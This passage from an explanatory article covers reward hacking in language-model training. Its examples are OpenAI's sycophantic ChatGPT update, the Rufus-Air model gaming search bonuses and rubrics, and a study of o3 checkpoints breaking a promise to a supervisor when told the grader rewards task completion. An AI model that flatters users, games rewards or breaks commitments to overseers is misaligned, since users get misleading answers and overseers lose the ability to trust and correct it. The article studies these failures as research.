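- Some expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said that its behavior felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

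OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. The company had to choose between the favorable measurements and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this reward because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward came from the same kind of rating. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a policy trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. The reference then misses the same flaws as the grader, as when a stronger judge applies the training rubric. Users also rate an answer soon after reading it, before they can know whether it led them to a bad decision. OpenAI made a similar point in its first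 account, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

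OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat behavior problems, such as deception or unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

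A sycophancy test would catch this fault if it came back, but the testers' impressions are more useful for catching faults that nobody has thought to measure. It is hard to say how much weight such impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI describes one case in which the testers were right and does not say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Neither account includes training curves or scores, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

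### Rufus-Air: one reward model, two sets of prompts

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The team ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could exploit each one's reward. Mathematics and programming, where programs check the answers, come early, and training against a learned reward model comes last. Like DeepSeek's budget, this order shortens the time the policy spends optimizing the riskiest reward. It doesn't protect what the policy learned earlier, because every stage updates the same parameters.

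Chang and colleagues also had trouble with simpler rewards. In the stage that taught the model to search the web, a bonus for putting the final answer in a box led it to guess without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. The model could still make two pointless searches and then answer from memory. They chose to look for this by reading transcripts instead of adding another rule.

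In the instruction-following stage, the developers scored answers with rubrics that listed only what an answer must do. The average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. When they tried rubrics of around ten items that included optional content, the policy began writing long, repetitive answers to cover as many items as possible. This supports the earlier explanation for the long medical answers.

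For the last stage, the developers used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, and subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong answers. The penalty applies only if the raw score is positive. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 5 points to every raw score would make the penalty apply to more overlong answers without changing how the model ranks answers.

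During the run, the team tracked the training reward and the average length of answers. Every five steps, they also measured the reward on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, which were not in the training set. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so the outside prompts test whether the policy's gains carry over to other requests, not whether the reward model is right. Suppose the policy's answers really improve by 1 point, and it also learns a confident tone that the reward model overrates by 2 points on any prompt. The reward then rises by 3 points on both the training and outside prompts, and the curves agree closely despite the error. A judge without that bias would measure a gain of 1 point.

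The policy had little chance to memorize answers in this run. At 768 prompts per iteration, it had used about 22,000 of the 75,815 training prompts by iteration 29. If the software didn't repeat prompts before finishing the set, each one was new to the policy in this stage when it appeared. The outside prompts from Arena-Hard were still useful because they are difficult open-ended tasks, whereas the training prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of mostly short conversations.

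Chang and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to compare the model before and after this stage. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing it rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the team's other checks during the stage, which covered mathematics and instruction following, changed by at most 1.3 points. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from errors in the Skywork model's scoring, but they could still reflect preferences that Skywork and Claude share, and no human readers rated the answers.

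Two measurements also can't show whether quality peaked before iteration 29. In the programming stage, the developers chose step 33 because the score on a separate programming benchmark peaked there. They give no such rule for the reward-model stage. They already had answers to the Arena-Hard prompts from every fifth step, so having Claude judge those too would have produced a reference curve at little extra cost.

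Other benchmarks did help the team choose the training prompts. When the team trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model's scores on stored answers had not predicted this. In HelpSteer3's own pairs, it scored the preferred answer 6.7 points higher on average, the widest gap among the three collections the team considered. The gap was narrowest, at 4.2 points, for HH-RLHF, which the team ended up using. The team concluded that the reward model could not consistently judge the policy's new answers to HelpSteer3's more complex instructions.

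A step budget doesn't carry over from one project to another, because the number of answers used per step varies. DeepSeek trained with preference rewards for 400 steps and Amazon for about 29 iterations, a 14-fold difference. But Amazon used 3,840 answers per iteration, about 111,000 in total. If DeepSeek kept the batch size of 512 from its first reinforcement-learning stage, its 400 steps used about 205,000 answers, some of them for reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. The two budgets would then differ by less than a factor of two in answers.

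### What the policy responds to

Even an error-free reference score doesn't show why a policy behaves well. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a policy that does what its developers intend will give the same answers as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) looked for the difference in checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had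 learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the grader in a real run rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint could therefore look honest on both curves but behave very differently once it expected another kind of reward. The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.
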